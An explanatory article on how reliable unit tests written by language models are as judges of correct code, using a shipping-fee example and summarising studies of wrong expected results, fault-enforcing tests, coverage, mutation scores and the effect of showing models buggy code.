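# How reliable are unit tests written by language models as judges of correct code?

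## What a unit test checks and how a generated one can be wrong

A unit test is a short program that runs one small piece of code, usually a single function, on chosen inputs and checks the outcome. Programmers keep these tests with the code and rerun them whenever it changes. The tests catch logic errors early and show when a later change breaks something that used to work. A test kept for the second purpose is called a regression test.

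Writing tests by hand is slow and costly, and researchers were building tools to generate them automatically long before language models existed. Programmers can now describe the tests they want in plain English, and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, will write tests that look like a colleague's. Often a model wrote the code as well. The tests may then be the main evidence that the code is correct, and they are good evidence only if their expected results are correct.

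### Inputs and expected results

Take an online shop that charges 5 for shipping on orders below 50 and nothing from 50 upward. A programmer writes this function:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison should use `>=` instead of `>`. An order of exactly 50 should ship free, but 50 is not greater than 50, so the customer pays 5 for shipping. Every other order total gets the right price.

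A test for this function can be one line long: `assert shipping(80) == 0`. The line calls the function with an order total of 80 and requires the answer to be 0. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls the part of a test that brings the code into the state to be examined the test prefix, and the statement of what should then hold the test oracle. The prefix is often longer, because it may have to build objects, fill a database or set up a mock, a stand-in for an outside service that the test should not contact. The expected result usually fits into a single assertion, the line that makes the test fail if the code gives another answer.

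An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. It may be an assertion, a person, or a reference solution, which is a program that someone trusts to be right and whose outputs serve as the expected results.

Choosing inputs is the half of writing a test that machines do well, because they can check automatically what each input does. A tool runs the function, records which lines ran, and tries other inputs until every line has run. It can discover from the code alone that an order of 80 reaches `return 0`, but it needs the shop's pricing rule to establish that 0 is the right price.

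*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the problem of telling desired behaviour from behaviour that may be wrong, for a given input. According to the survey, nearly four decades of work on generating inputs had produced many advances, but none dealt with checking the results.

Two kinds of check partly avoid this problem. A crash is nearly always a fault, so a tool can watch for crashes without any information about the program's purpose. In metamorphic testing, a tester checks a relation that must hold between two runs, without needing to know the right answer for either. For the shop, a sensible relation is that a bigger order never costs more to ship than a smaller one. Both checks take little effort, but the faulty function above passes them because it doesn't crash and its price never rises as the order grows.

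A full written specification would settle which outputs are correct if it were precise enough for a machine to apply, but most industrial testers don't have one. Barr and colleagues write that when there is no specification and partial checks aren't enough, the final source of information is a person, who may know informal expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

### Where the expected result comes from

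Some tools don't need a person to specify the correct behaviour because they take the program's present behaviour as the standard. *Automatic Generation of Unit Regression Tests* describes a tool that creates a valid input and runs it on the current version of the program. The tool then calls observer methods, which report an object's state but are not themselves under test, and writes the values they return into assertions. Developers can run the finished test on later versions to see whether the behaviour has changed.

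Two well-known generators for the Java programming language work on this principle. EvoSuite searches for inputs that satisfy a coverage criterion, for instance that every branch of the code runs at least once, and then adds assertions. The paper that introduced it, *EvoSuite* (2011), explains that the assertions summarise the code's current behaviour and that the tool suggests them to the developer as possible oracles. Randoop strings together method calls semi-randomly and records the results. According to the Randoop manual (2024), its regression tests assert the current behaviour of the code, including any exception (an error signal that interrupts the program) that the code throws. By default the tool treats every exception as correct. This is reasonable because a method may require a sorted list, and a tool that doesn't know this would report a bug each time it passed in an unsorted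 one.

Besides recording behaviour, Randoop checks a few general contracts that any Java object should satisfy, such as being equal to itself, and writes violations into a separate file of error-revealing tests. According to the manual, users should fix those errors before adding the regression tests to a project. But no general contract covers shipping prices, so a tool of this kind, run on the function above with an input of 50, would get 5 and write `assert shipping(50) == 5`.

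Using a function's current outputs as the expected results is a reasonable tradeoff for regression testing. The tests will expose mistakes introduced later, but if a recorded output is already wrong, they will fail any version that corrects it.

A person who knows the shop instead starts from the rule and arrives at 0. The difference is clearest when a test fails. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes a developer investigating whether the fault lies in the code or in the test. An automatic generator that treats the code as correct repairs the test or throws it away without investigating. People can be wrong too, and two engineers on the same project may disagree about what the code should do. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) raises this point, then assumes in its definitions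 that everybody agrees.

A language model can test what the code does or what it should do, depending on its prompt. Given only the faulty function, it can infer from `total > 50` that shipping costs 5 on an order of 50 and assert that cost, as a recording tool would. Given only the sentence "shipping is free from 50 upward", it can assert that shipping on that order is free, as the shop's own tester would. Given both, it has two conflicting answers for an order of 50, and the prompt doesn't specify which is correct.

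Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, ask more generally what someone could cite to defend a test's verdict, and they distinguish seven possible answers. The table applies each answer to an order of exactly 50.

| What the expected result rests on | What it gives for an order of 50 | Does it expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The present code | 5 | No |
| A written description of intended behaviour | 0 | Yes |
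| A separate implementation | Whatever that program returns | Yes, if that program is right |
| The model's own knowledge, with nothing to consult | A guess from how shops usually word such offers | Perhaps |
| A person's judgement | 0, if the person knows the rule | Yes |
| An earlier version of the program | Whatever that version returned | Only if the fault is new |
| General signs of health, such as not crashing | No particular number | No |

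Two identical assertions can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust. Mughal and Bilal stress that their ordering of sources is conceptual and that they did not measure error rates. A sloppy specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested reference program.

A recording tool such as EvoSuite runs the code and writes its assertions from the results, so they match what the code does. A model that only reads the code has to predict the results, and it can get the arithmetic wrong. But it can also pick up hints that a recording tool doesn't use about what the code was meant to do, such as a variable named `free_from` or a comment that contradicts the line below it.

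*Large Language Models for Software Testing* (Augusto, Bertolino and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers typically give a model that is to write oracles: the program under test, the test prefix, further context and examples. None of these has to state what the program is for. A description of the program may also come from the code itself. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads buggy code and writes a docstring, the short explanatory text at the head of a function. If a second model writes tests from this docstring alone, the tests still inherit the bug, even though that model never sees the code.

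How the surrounding software handles a test matters as much as how the model writes it. Suppose the model writes `assert shipping(50) == 0`, which is correct but fails on the faulty function. If the software keeps only tests that pass, it will drop this one or send it back for repair until the expected value is 5. Even if the model started from the shop's rule, the tests that remain will match what the code does.

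### Four outcomes of one test

To evaluate a test against a particular fault, a researcher runs it on both the faulty and the correct version of the code. Each run either passes or fails, which gives four possible results. Charoosaei and colleagues name each one.

| Test | On the faulty code (`> 50`) | On the correct code (`>= 50`) | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gives 0 | Fails (returns 5) | Passes | Fault-revealing |
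| 50 gives 5 | Passes | Fails (returns 0) | Fault-enforcing |
| 80 gives 0 | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| 20 gives 0 | Fails (returns 5) | Fails (returns 5) | Invalid |

Developers want fault-revealing tests. A fault-enforcing test (some papers call it "misguided") causes harm later. It passes when somebody adds it, so it seems to be further evidence that the code is correct. It fails when somebody fixes the function, who then has to work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong.

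A test is weak only relative to a particular fault. The test "80 gives 0" doesn't check the charge for an order of exactly 50, but it would expose a function that charged 5 on every order. An invalid test usually has a wrong expected result, as in the table, where the correct charge for an order of 20 is 5. It can also fail on both versions for other reasons, such as relying on a file that doesn't exist.

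A working developer has only one of the table's two columns of results, the one for the faulty function. On that function, "50 gives 0" and "20 gives 0" both fail in the same way, expecting 0 and getting 5, while "50 gives 5" and "80 gives 0" both pass. The developer needs to know the shop's rule to tell which failure reveals the fault and which comes from a wrong test, or which passing test is correct but misses the fault and which expects the faulty result. This is the oracle problem again. Researchers can sort tests into four classes only because they have a correct version of the function, usually because they planted the fault themselves or the project has since fixed it.

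### Coverage and mutation score

Without a correct version of the code, the usual measure of tests is coverage, the share of lines or branches that they execute. For example, a suite (a set of tests that run together) might contain two tests, "80 gives 0" and "20 gives 5". The first makes the condition true and runs `return 0`, and the second makes it false and runs `return 5`, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. Both assertions are right and both tests pass, but they miss the fault, which appears only when the order total is exactly 50. Coverage doesn't measure whether any test tried that value.

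Coverage doesn't depend on the assertions. If both tests called the function without checking its answers, coverage would still be 100%. Coverage is useful for finding lines that never ran, since no test has checked them. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that high coverage, the goal of some test-generation tools, does not directly encode what the program is meant to do.

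Mutation testing is a stricter check of a test suite. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

Here are five mutants of the correct shipping function:

- `>=` becomes `>`
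- `>=` becomes `<`
- the threshold 50 becomes 51
- the fee of 5 becomes 6
- the free price of 0 becomes 1

The suite with full coverage kills three of them. Reversing the comparison charges 5 for an order of 80, and changing the fee or the free price also makes a test fail. The `>` mutant and the 51 mutant survive because both still charge nothing for 80 and 5 for 20. The score is therefore 3 out of 5, or 60%. Adding the test "50 gives 0" kills both survivors and raises the score to 100%. The `>` mutant is the original programmer's bug, so in this example the mutation score revealed a gap in the tests that the coverage figure did not.

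Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave identically to the original function on every input, so no correct test can detect them. Suppose the last line of the correct function were `if total < 50: return 5`, and the tool changed `<` to `<=`. The change could matter only for a total of 50, and the branch above has already returned for that total. This mutant isn't a fault, but if it stays in the count, the best possible suite scores 5 out of 6, or 83%.

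No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers approximate. Charoosaei and colleagues ask a language model to write a test that passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and they keep the mutant only if one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. This method discards genuine faults that the model fails to detect along with the equivalent mutants, so the remaining faults are probably somewhat easier to find than the full set.

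Mutation testing also relies on the starting program being correct. When the faulty function is mutated, one of the mutants changes `>` to `>=`, which makes the program correct. The fault-enforcing test "50 gives 5" passes on the original and fails on this mutant, so the mutant counts as killed and the score rises even though the test has rejected the correct program.

### False acceptance and false rejection

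Papers on this subject often report "false positives", but the phrase has two opposite meanings. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, a true positive is a test that fails when it should, so a false positive would be a test that fails on correct code. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model classifies assertions as correct or incorrect, and "positive" means that it judged the assertion correct. A false positive would then be an incorrect assertion that the model accepted. A reader who confuses the two meanings will mistake a tool that raises false alarms for one that lets bugs pass.

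A false acceptance occurs when a wrong program passes all the tests. A false rejection occurs when a correct program fails because a test is wrong. In code review, a false rejection interrupts someone who then finds nothing wrong with the code, and it is commonly called a false alarm.

Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness formally for test oracles. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts behaviour a, and G(a) mean that a is correct. An oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), which rules out false acceptance because everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), which rules out false rejection because it accepts everything correct. They write that in general no test oracle can be both, and that G is an ideal nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. The shipping rule is trivial in this sense, so its G can be known.

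In the shop example, the suite "80 gives 0" and "20 gives 5" passes the faulty function, which is a false acceptance. If "50 gives 5" replaces "20 gives 5", the suite makes both errors, because it passes the faulty function and fails the correct one. False rejection can also happen without a wrong number. Liang and colleagues describe a test for a sorting function that accepts only one order among items with equal keys, although the requirement doesn't specify one, so a correct program can fail the test.

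Adding tests to a suite can make false acceptances less likely but false rejections more likely. A program must pass every test to count as correct, so a faulty program is accepted only if all the tests miss its fault, whereas one wrong assertion is enough to reject a correct program.

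## Expected results written from a description alone

A model that sees only a description of the task has no faulty code to copy from, but it also has no program to run, so it has to work out every expected result itself. Hiding the code doesn't help if the description is a docstring generated from that code.

Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write complete unit tests from the descriptions in seven sets of programming problems. They then examined the incorrect tests by hand and sorted them by cause. In some, the input was invalid, as a negative order total would be in the shop example. In the others, the input was valid but the expected output was wrong.

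| Problem set | Bad input | Wrong expected output |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short functions) | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| MBPP (basic exercises) | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| HumanEval-Pro (harder version) | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| MBPP-Pro (harder version) | 17.1% | 82.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 20.3% | 79.7% |
| ULT (built to evaluate test generation) | 9.4% | 90.6% |
| TestEval (built to evaluate test generation) | 0% | Left blank |

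On the six sets with both figures, wrong expected outputs account for 80% to 91% of the incorrect tests.

These are shares of the incorrect tests, so they don't show how common incorrect tests are. To measure that, Huang and colleagues gave each model a description and an input and asked it to write the expected output as an assertion. They used 20 inputs per problem and checked the answers against the benchmark's reference solution. The next table gives the share of correct expected outputs for GPT-4.1-nano and the larger GPT-4.1-mini, and the share of problems on which GPT-4.1-mini got all its outputs right.

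| Problem set | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini, whole problem right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 72% | 80% | 27% |
| MBPP | 69% | 78% | 37% |
| HumanEval-Pro | 53% | 63% | 10% |
| MBPP-Pro | 54% | 66% | 19% |
| TestEval | 42% | 55% | 3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 31% | 46% | 5% |
| ULT | 14% | 20% | 1% |

GPT-4.1-mini got one in five expected outputs wrong on the easy problems of HumanEval and four in five wrong on ULT. GPT-4.1-nano wrote the inputs for all of these experiments, and some of the errors may come from inputs that the description doesn't cover.

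The last column matters most to anyone who wants to judge code with these tests. On nearly three quarters of the HumanEval problems, a suite of GPT-4.1-mini's assertions would have rejected a correct solution. That is bad, but better than 80% accuracy on individual outputs would suggest. If the errors were independent, all 20 outputs would be right on only about 1% of problems (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012), but they were all right on 27%. The errors therefore cluster on certain problems, probably those where the model misread the rule or couldn't carry it out.

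### Working out an output without running anything

*DuET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this task test output prediction and defines it as a function f: D × I → O, which takes a problem description d and an input i and returns the correct output. If correct code is available, running it on i gives the answer. Otherwise, a model has to turn d into a procedure and carry it out on i step by step, and it can make mistakes at either stage.

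Suppose the shop also ships every tenth order free, and a test checks the total shipping cost for a list of a customer's 37 order totals. The rule is still about as easy to understand, but working out the answer now takes 37 comparisons, a running count and a running sum, and one slip makes the expected result wrong. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the slips are independent, it will complete 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. Real slips are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how a model can understand a task perfectly and still write a wrong assertion for a long input.

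Han and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024, the output prediction problems of LiveCodeBench, and it got 66% of them right on its own. They then tried two kinds of help. In the first, the model wrote a program from the description and the researchers ran it on the input. In the second, the model wrote pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and stepped through it itself to reach an output.

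When the model's program was correct, running it gave the right output every time on the 76 most recent problems. On those same problems, stepping through pseudocode gave the right output 87% of the time, even though the model understood them well enough to program them. When the program was faulty, running it gave the right output only 39% of the time, compared with 54% for stepping through pseudocode. Stepping often beat running until the program had to execute about 100 lines, and beyond that, stepping became less accurate. A weighted vote over ten answers of each kind reached 81% on the full set of 442 problems, against 74% for a vote over the model's unaided answers.

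The system that Huang and colleagues built, also called Nexus, uses similar ideas. The model first drafts expected results, and four prompts with different roles then criticise them. One role is to trace a likely algorithm by hand, and removing that role lowered accuracy on HumanEval more than removing any other. Next the model writes a candidate program. The system runs the assertions against it and sends any that fail back for correction, up to five times. With GPT-4.1-mini this raised the share of correct outputs from 80% to 94% on HumanEval and from 55% to 81% on TestEval, but only from 20% to 23% on ULT. The method's weakness is that if the candidate program is faulty, the loop can turn a correct expected result into a wrong one that agrees with the program. Benchmark builders, who usually have a trusted reference solution, can take the outputs from that instead.

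The output of complicated code is harder to predict, even for a model that can read the code. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025), models predicted the output correctly on 72% of the less complex problems and 36% of the more complex ones.

### Ten real bugs restated as requirements

The requirements that companies write are usually vaguer than the tidy descriptions in benchmark problems. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried to reproduce such requirements using Defects4J, a public collection of real Java bugs that includes the faulty and fixed versions of each program. They took ten bugs from Lang, a library of mostly string and number utilities. For each bug, they compared the two versions, wrote a business requirement in everyday language for the corrected behaviour, and wrote their own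 oracle in code as a gold standard.

Five models then received the requirement, along with the class name and method signature their code needed to compile, but no source code or examples. Each had to write a Java oracle, a small program that gives the expected outcome for any input. This is harder than writing a single assertion because the oracle has to generalise. Ma and Eisty ran the oracles on their hand-built test cases and compared the answers with their gold standard and with the running system.

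| Model | Agreement with the requirement | Agreement with the running system |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 86% |
| Llama-3 70B | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 84% | 81% |
| Gemma-3n | 71% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 64% |

Four of the five models agreed slightly more closely with the requirement than with the system, as one would expect of models that had read only the requirement. But the gap is two or three points in an average over ten bugs, and a 30-point change on a single bug could produce it. The gap is also hard to interpret because Ma and Eisty describe the running system only as the actual implementation in Defects4J, so a disagreement with it could mean that the model was wrong or that it had caught the fault. Their gold standard differed from the system on about 4% of cases.

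Accuracy can also overstate a model's performance if most test cases have the same outcome. Ma and Eisty therefore report macro-averaged F1 as well, which weights each possible outcome equally and has a maximum of 1. Measured against the requirement, the score was 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.56 for Mistral-7B.

Scores varied more between bugs than between the better models. All five models got a bug about time zones and calendars completely right. They did worst on a bug where the program must choose a number type by counting a decimal's digits, with F1 scores from 0.20 to 0.55 against the running system. This fits the idea that models predict poorly when they have to count through an input, although the requirement was also vague about the thresholds. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85 on a bug about whitespace that the program should leave in place, even though ChatGPT 5.1, which Ma and Eisty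 used to rate the requirements, gave this one the lowest ambiguity rating of the ten. It rated the time zone requirement as one of the two most ambiguous. Across all ten bugs the ratings did not predict accuracy, but a sample this small could reveal only a very strong relationship.

Ma and Eisty call the study a pilot. It covers one library in one language, and they left out oracles that didn't compile instead of counting them as failures. They also wrote each requirement after looking at the fix, so it describes the exact behaviour that the programmer got wrong, which an ordinary requirement might not mention.

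### Recent code and the effect of context

Defects4J has been public since 2014, so models have probably seen its bugs and their fixes in training. Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, avoided this problem by collecting 13,866 assertions that developers had added to 135 open-source Java projects after 1 September 2024, later than the training cut-off of every model in the study. They removed each assertion and asked ten open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to fill it in from the preceding lines of the test and the source code of the methods that the test calls. Seeing part of the implementation makes this task easier than working from a description.

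The best models, two versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, produced an assertion that matched the developer's about 29% of the time. The smallest model did so about 3% of the time. A match means that one assertion contains the other character for character, so equivalent checks written differently don't count, and the match rate understates how many assertions were correct.

Molinelli and colleagues examined 79 assertions that one of the Qwen models had written for four projects. Of these, 32 didn't compile, 8 failed and 39 passed. A manual check confirmed that the 8 failing assertions were wrong and the 39 passing ones were right, so about one in six of the assertions that compiled had the wrong expected result. Tests with the passing assertions had an average mutation score of 43%, compared with 45% with the developers' assertions and 19% with none.

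One project raises the 43% average considerably. There the generated assertions scored 79% and the developers' 61%. In the other three projects the generated assertions did worse, averaging about 31% against the developers' 40%. Developers often wrote exact values that a model could hardly guess, such as a long encoded string. The model tended to write weaker assertions that were still correct, for example by comparing a result with something that appeared earlier in the test. Such assertions don't require the model to predict an exact value, but they can miss faults that an exact value would catch.

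Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, tested whether generated assertions expose faults. They took 36 recent Java bugs, each with a test that reveals it, deleted the assertions and had two models write new ones: GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, which specialises in code. They counted an answer as accurate if the resulting test revealed the bug. Any code in the prompt came from the faulty version, and the prompt didn't mention a bug.

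| What the prompt contained | Compiled | Fault-revealing |
|---|---|---|
| The test without its assertions | 49% | 41% |
| The same, plus the method under test | 59% | 40% |
| The same, plus the whole class under test | 76% | 54% |

Including the whole class in the prompt helped, but mainly because more assertions compiled. Of the assertions that compiled, 83% revealed the fault when the model saw only the test, compared with 70% when it also saw the class (the second column divided by the first). With the class in the prompt, 71% of answers failed on the faulty version, and 54% also passed on the fixed one. The other 17% failed on both versions, so they were invalid tests.

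The style of the prompt mattered more than the code in it. With a plain instruction, 55% of the generated tests revealed the fault, and with three added examples from the same project, 51% did. Prompts that told GPT-4o-mini to reason in stages got about 30%, largely because fewer than half of those answers compiled. All 36 tests already contained an input that triggers the bug, so the study tested only whether the model could write the expected results. It included no bug-free code, so it could not measure false alarms.

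Molinelli and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding the whole class changed their match rate by less than one point. The two results are compatible because Molinelli's prompts always included the called methods, which gave the model much of what it needed, and the matching didn't require the assertion to compile. *Evaluating the Impact of Software Context*, from Delft University of Technology, also found that the class under test improved assertions more than any other context. Written documentation helped when the prompt contained little code, but had little effect or did harm when the prompt contained more code.

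### Models of 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment with a 2026 frontier model. Han and colleagues note that the output prediction part of LiveCodeBench does not yet support newer models. The fall in error rates therefore has to be estimated from studies that each differ in some way. These studies suggest that, for models that reason before answering, errors have become uncommon on short, simple tasks but remain frequent on long or complicated ones.

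The clearest evidence is about the second stage of prediction, carrying out a known procedure. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, gave models the source code and an input and asked for the output, without letting them run code or use other tools. They built 400 cases from 371 programs and gave each program a shorter and a longer input. One program loops over a string of zeros and ones, with 5 characters in the short input and 1,002 in the long one.

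OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the study, got 93% of the short cases and 77% of the long ones right at high reasoning, but 46% and 33% at minimum reasoning. Across all the models, switching to the longer input turned 528 correct answers wrong and 147 wrong answers correct, out of 2,397 pairs of Python cases. A longer input also changes the values and the path through the code, so length may not be the only cause. On a particularly intricate routine from a network analysis library, the best model answered 6 of 120 questions.

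A model with only a description also has to infer the procedure, so its results would often be worse than these. They could be better in some cases, because a description may allow a shortcut that is hard to see in the code.

Older benchmarks can make models look better than they are, so a low error rate on a familiar one is weak evidence of how models will do on new code. According to *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), models get near-perfect scores on the original examples of a well-known output prediction benchmark, but their scores drop sharply when researchers keep the programs and change the inputs.

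Two studies counted wrong assertions in complete tests by recent models. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 wrote tests for whole code repositories in five languages. Depending on the model, the language and the context in the prompt, between 9% and 47% of the tests failed because of their logic or assertions, a broader category than wrong expected results. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports much lower rates. Between 13% and 18% of the tests by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B failed for any reason. Wrong expected results made up 15.6% of the tests that the researchers excluded, so probably only a few per cent of all tests. But the study was about regression testing, where an assertion is right if it agrees with the existing program.

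*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing expected results written from a description alone. The study used five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-Mini and DeepSeek-v4-flash, and collected 6,066 faulty programs that models had written, keeping only the fault that was hardest to trigger for each task. The generated test inputs triggered roughly a third of these faults, so tests with correct expected results would have caught that many. The actual tests caught 1% to 2%. When the models wrote the expected results from the task description without seeing the code, detection improved by only around 6.6% on average. The models were smaller ones and the faults were deliberately difficult, so the result is weak evidence about everyday accuracy, but it shows that hiding the code removes only one source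 of wrong expected results.

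## Tests written by a model that sees buggy code

Most tools that use a language model to write tests include the code under test in the prompt. The code helps the model choose inputs and write tests that compile, but if it contains a bug, the model may mistake the faulty behaviour for the intended behaviour. The same can happen when a model tests a program it has just written. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examines this order of work.

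Lang, the Java library that Ma and Eisty studied, once had a bug that shows how this happens. Its method `StringUtils.equals` should return true if two pieces of text contain the same characters, even if they are stored in different kinds of object. For example, "abc" in a `String` should equal "abc" in a `StringBuilder`, another Java object that holds text. The faulty version calls Java's own `equals` method for strings, which returns true only if the other object is also a `String`, so it returns false for this pair. The fixed version compares the characters.

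Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, showed a model the faulty version and asked for tests. The model took the unequal result as intended and wrote a test that requires it, in effect:

```
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

This test is fault-enforcing because it passes on the faulty method and fails on the fixed one. The mistake is easy to make, since the faulty line looks like ordinary Java and does return false here. The main clues that the line is wrong are the method's name and the declared type of its arguments, which covers every kind of text object. A test that compared two `String` objects would have been weak, because both versions get that case right.

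### The experiment on Defects4J

The bug comes from Defects4J, whose version 3.0 holds 854 bugs from 17 open-source Java projects. Each entry contains the faulty code, the fixed code and the developers' own tests, including tests that expose the bug. To sort new tests into the four classes, researchers treat the developers' fix as correct, so a test that requires some other reasonable behaviour counts as wrong.

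Zhao and colleagues selected 318 methods from 233 of these bugs. Each method had to exist in both the faulty and fixed versions and be callable from a test. The faulty version had to fail at least one of the developers' tests, which ruled out changes that only tidied the code or made it faster. The researchers used 11 models from six companies, all from 2025 or earlier, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4. Two of the models can run with or without a reasoning stage, which made 13 configurations.

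Each prompt contained the method and some of its context, such as the other methods in its class, but no separate description of the method's purpose. Each configuration wrote tests for all 318 methods twice, once from the faulty code and once from the fixed code, producing about 3,500 tests each time.

| Share of all tests | Model saw the faulty code | Model saw the fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 3.84% | 0.46% |
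| Fault-revealing | 2.98% | 8.51% |

These shares are small because most tests never exercise the fault. When the models saw the faulty code, about 58% of the tests were weak, 16% were invalid, and most of the rest didn't compile.

About 7% of the tests written from faulty code gave different results on the faulty and fixed versions, compared with 9% of those written from fixed code. The bug therefore did not change the choice of inputs very much, but it changed the expected results a great deal. Among the tests that gave different results, the expected results matched the bug in 57% of cases when the model had seen the faulty code, compared with 5% when it had seen the fixed code.

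The right-hand column shows how well the same models could do if the code in the prompt were correct. Users can't achieve those results in practice, because nobody has the fixed code when they need a test to find the bug. Zhao and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations, most of which gave the models correct code, probably overestimated the models' ability to find bugs.

### How to count misled tests

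Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had already tried to measure how seeing incorrect code affects the tests a model writes. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, short programming exercises with either a correct or an incorrect program, then ran the models' tests on the incorrect one. On average, 34.8% of the tests passed when the model had seen the incorrect program, compared with 26.3% when it had seen the correct one. They interpreted the pass rate as the share of tests that use the incorrect program's behaviour as the expected result.

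Zhao and colleagues object that a test can pass on faulty code without asserting anything false. In the shop example, the test "80 gives 0" passes on the faulty function and is also right. In their data, about 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty version also passed on the fixed version. Only the other 6% asserted the faulty behaviour, so counting every test that passes on faulty code would exaggerate the problem about sixteenfold.

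The objection is correct about what the number means, but the main finding of Huang and colleagues survives it. They also reported how many tests passed on the correct program, and the two pass rates together remove the weak tests:

(weak + fault-revealing) − (weak + fault-enforcing) = fault-revealing − fault-enforcing

For models that had seen the correct program, the share of tests that pass on the correct program minus the share that pass on the incorrect one was 62.3 − 26.3 = 36 points. For models that had seen the incorrect program, the difference was about 47.0 − 34.8 = 12 points. The 24-point fall means that there were fewer fault-revealing tests, more fault-enforcing ones, or both. On the Defects4J results, the difference fell from about 8 points to −1. The effect is probably larger in the exercises because the incorrect programs there were failed attempts at a whole task, which can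 be wrong on many inputs, whereas a bug in a released library usually affects only a few.

Huang and colleagues also tested models given a proper description of the task as well as the code. With the description alone, about 72% of the tests were correct. Adding a correct program barely changed this (74%), but adding an incorrect one lowered it to 47%. The models didn't reliably follow the correct description when the code conflicted with it.

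### Which tests the models find likely

Counting tests shows what the models wrote. Zhao and colleagues also measured how probable a model considers each kind of test, given the code in the prompt. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The sequence score of a test T, given code C, is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

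S(T, C) = (1/|T|) Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here |T| is the number of tokens in the test and tᵢ is the i-th token. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means that the model assigns the test a higher probability. Dividing by |T| lets researchers compare long tests with short ones.

The researchers used three open models because they needed to read the models' probabilities. No model scored tests written by a model from the same company, since it might favour its own style.

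| Scoring model | Kind of test | Given the faulty code | Given the fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fault-enforcing | −1.21 | −1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fault-revealing | −1.30 | −1.23 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | Fault-enforcing | −1.59 | −1.75 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | Fault-revealing | −1.75 | −1.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Fault-enforcing | −2.29 | −2.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Fault-revealing | −2.50 | −2.42 |

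All three models assigned higher probability to fault-enforcing tests when given the faulty code, and to fault-revealing tests when given the fixed code. A difference of 0.10 in log-probability per token multiplies the probability of a 100-token test by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the fault-enforcing tests came from prompts with faulty code, and most of the fault-revealing ones from prompts with fixed code. A test may fit the code in its prompt in many small ways unrelated to the bug, such as its choice of inputs. The scores do show that the preference carries over to models that didn't write the tests.

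### Why reasoning models did worse

Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. In this experiment they wrote more fault-enforcing tests and fewer fault-revealing ones than the other models, although they did better when the code was correct.

| Configurations | Fault-enforcing, from faulty code | Fault-revealing, from faulty code | Fault-revealing, from fixed code |
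|---|---|---|---|
| Six without reasoning | 2.94% | 3.51% | 7.96% |
| Seven with reasoning | 4.61% | 2.54% | 8.99% |

OpenAI's o4-mini is an extreme case. When it was given fixed code, 9.5% of its tests were fault-revealing, but when it was given faulty code, only 1.4% were, and 5.2% were fault-enforcing. Across the 13 configurations, those that wrote a larger share of fault-revealing tests from fixed code also tended to write a larger share of fault-enforcing tests from faulty code (a correlation of 0.72). Zhao and colleagues suggest that models that understand code better are easier to mislead.

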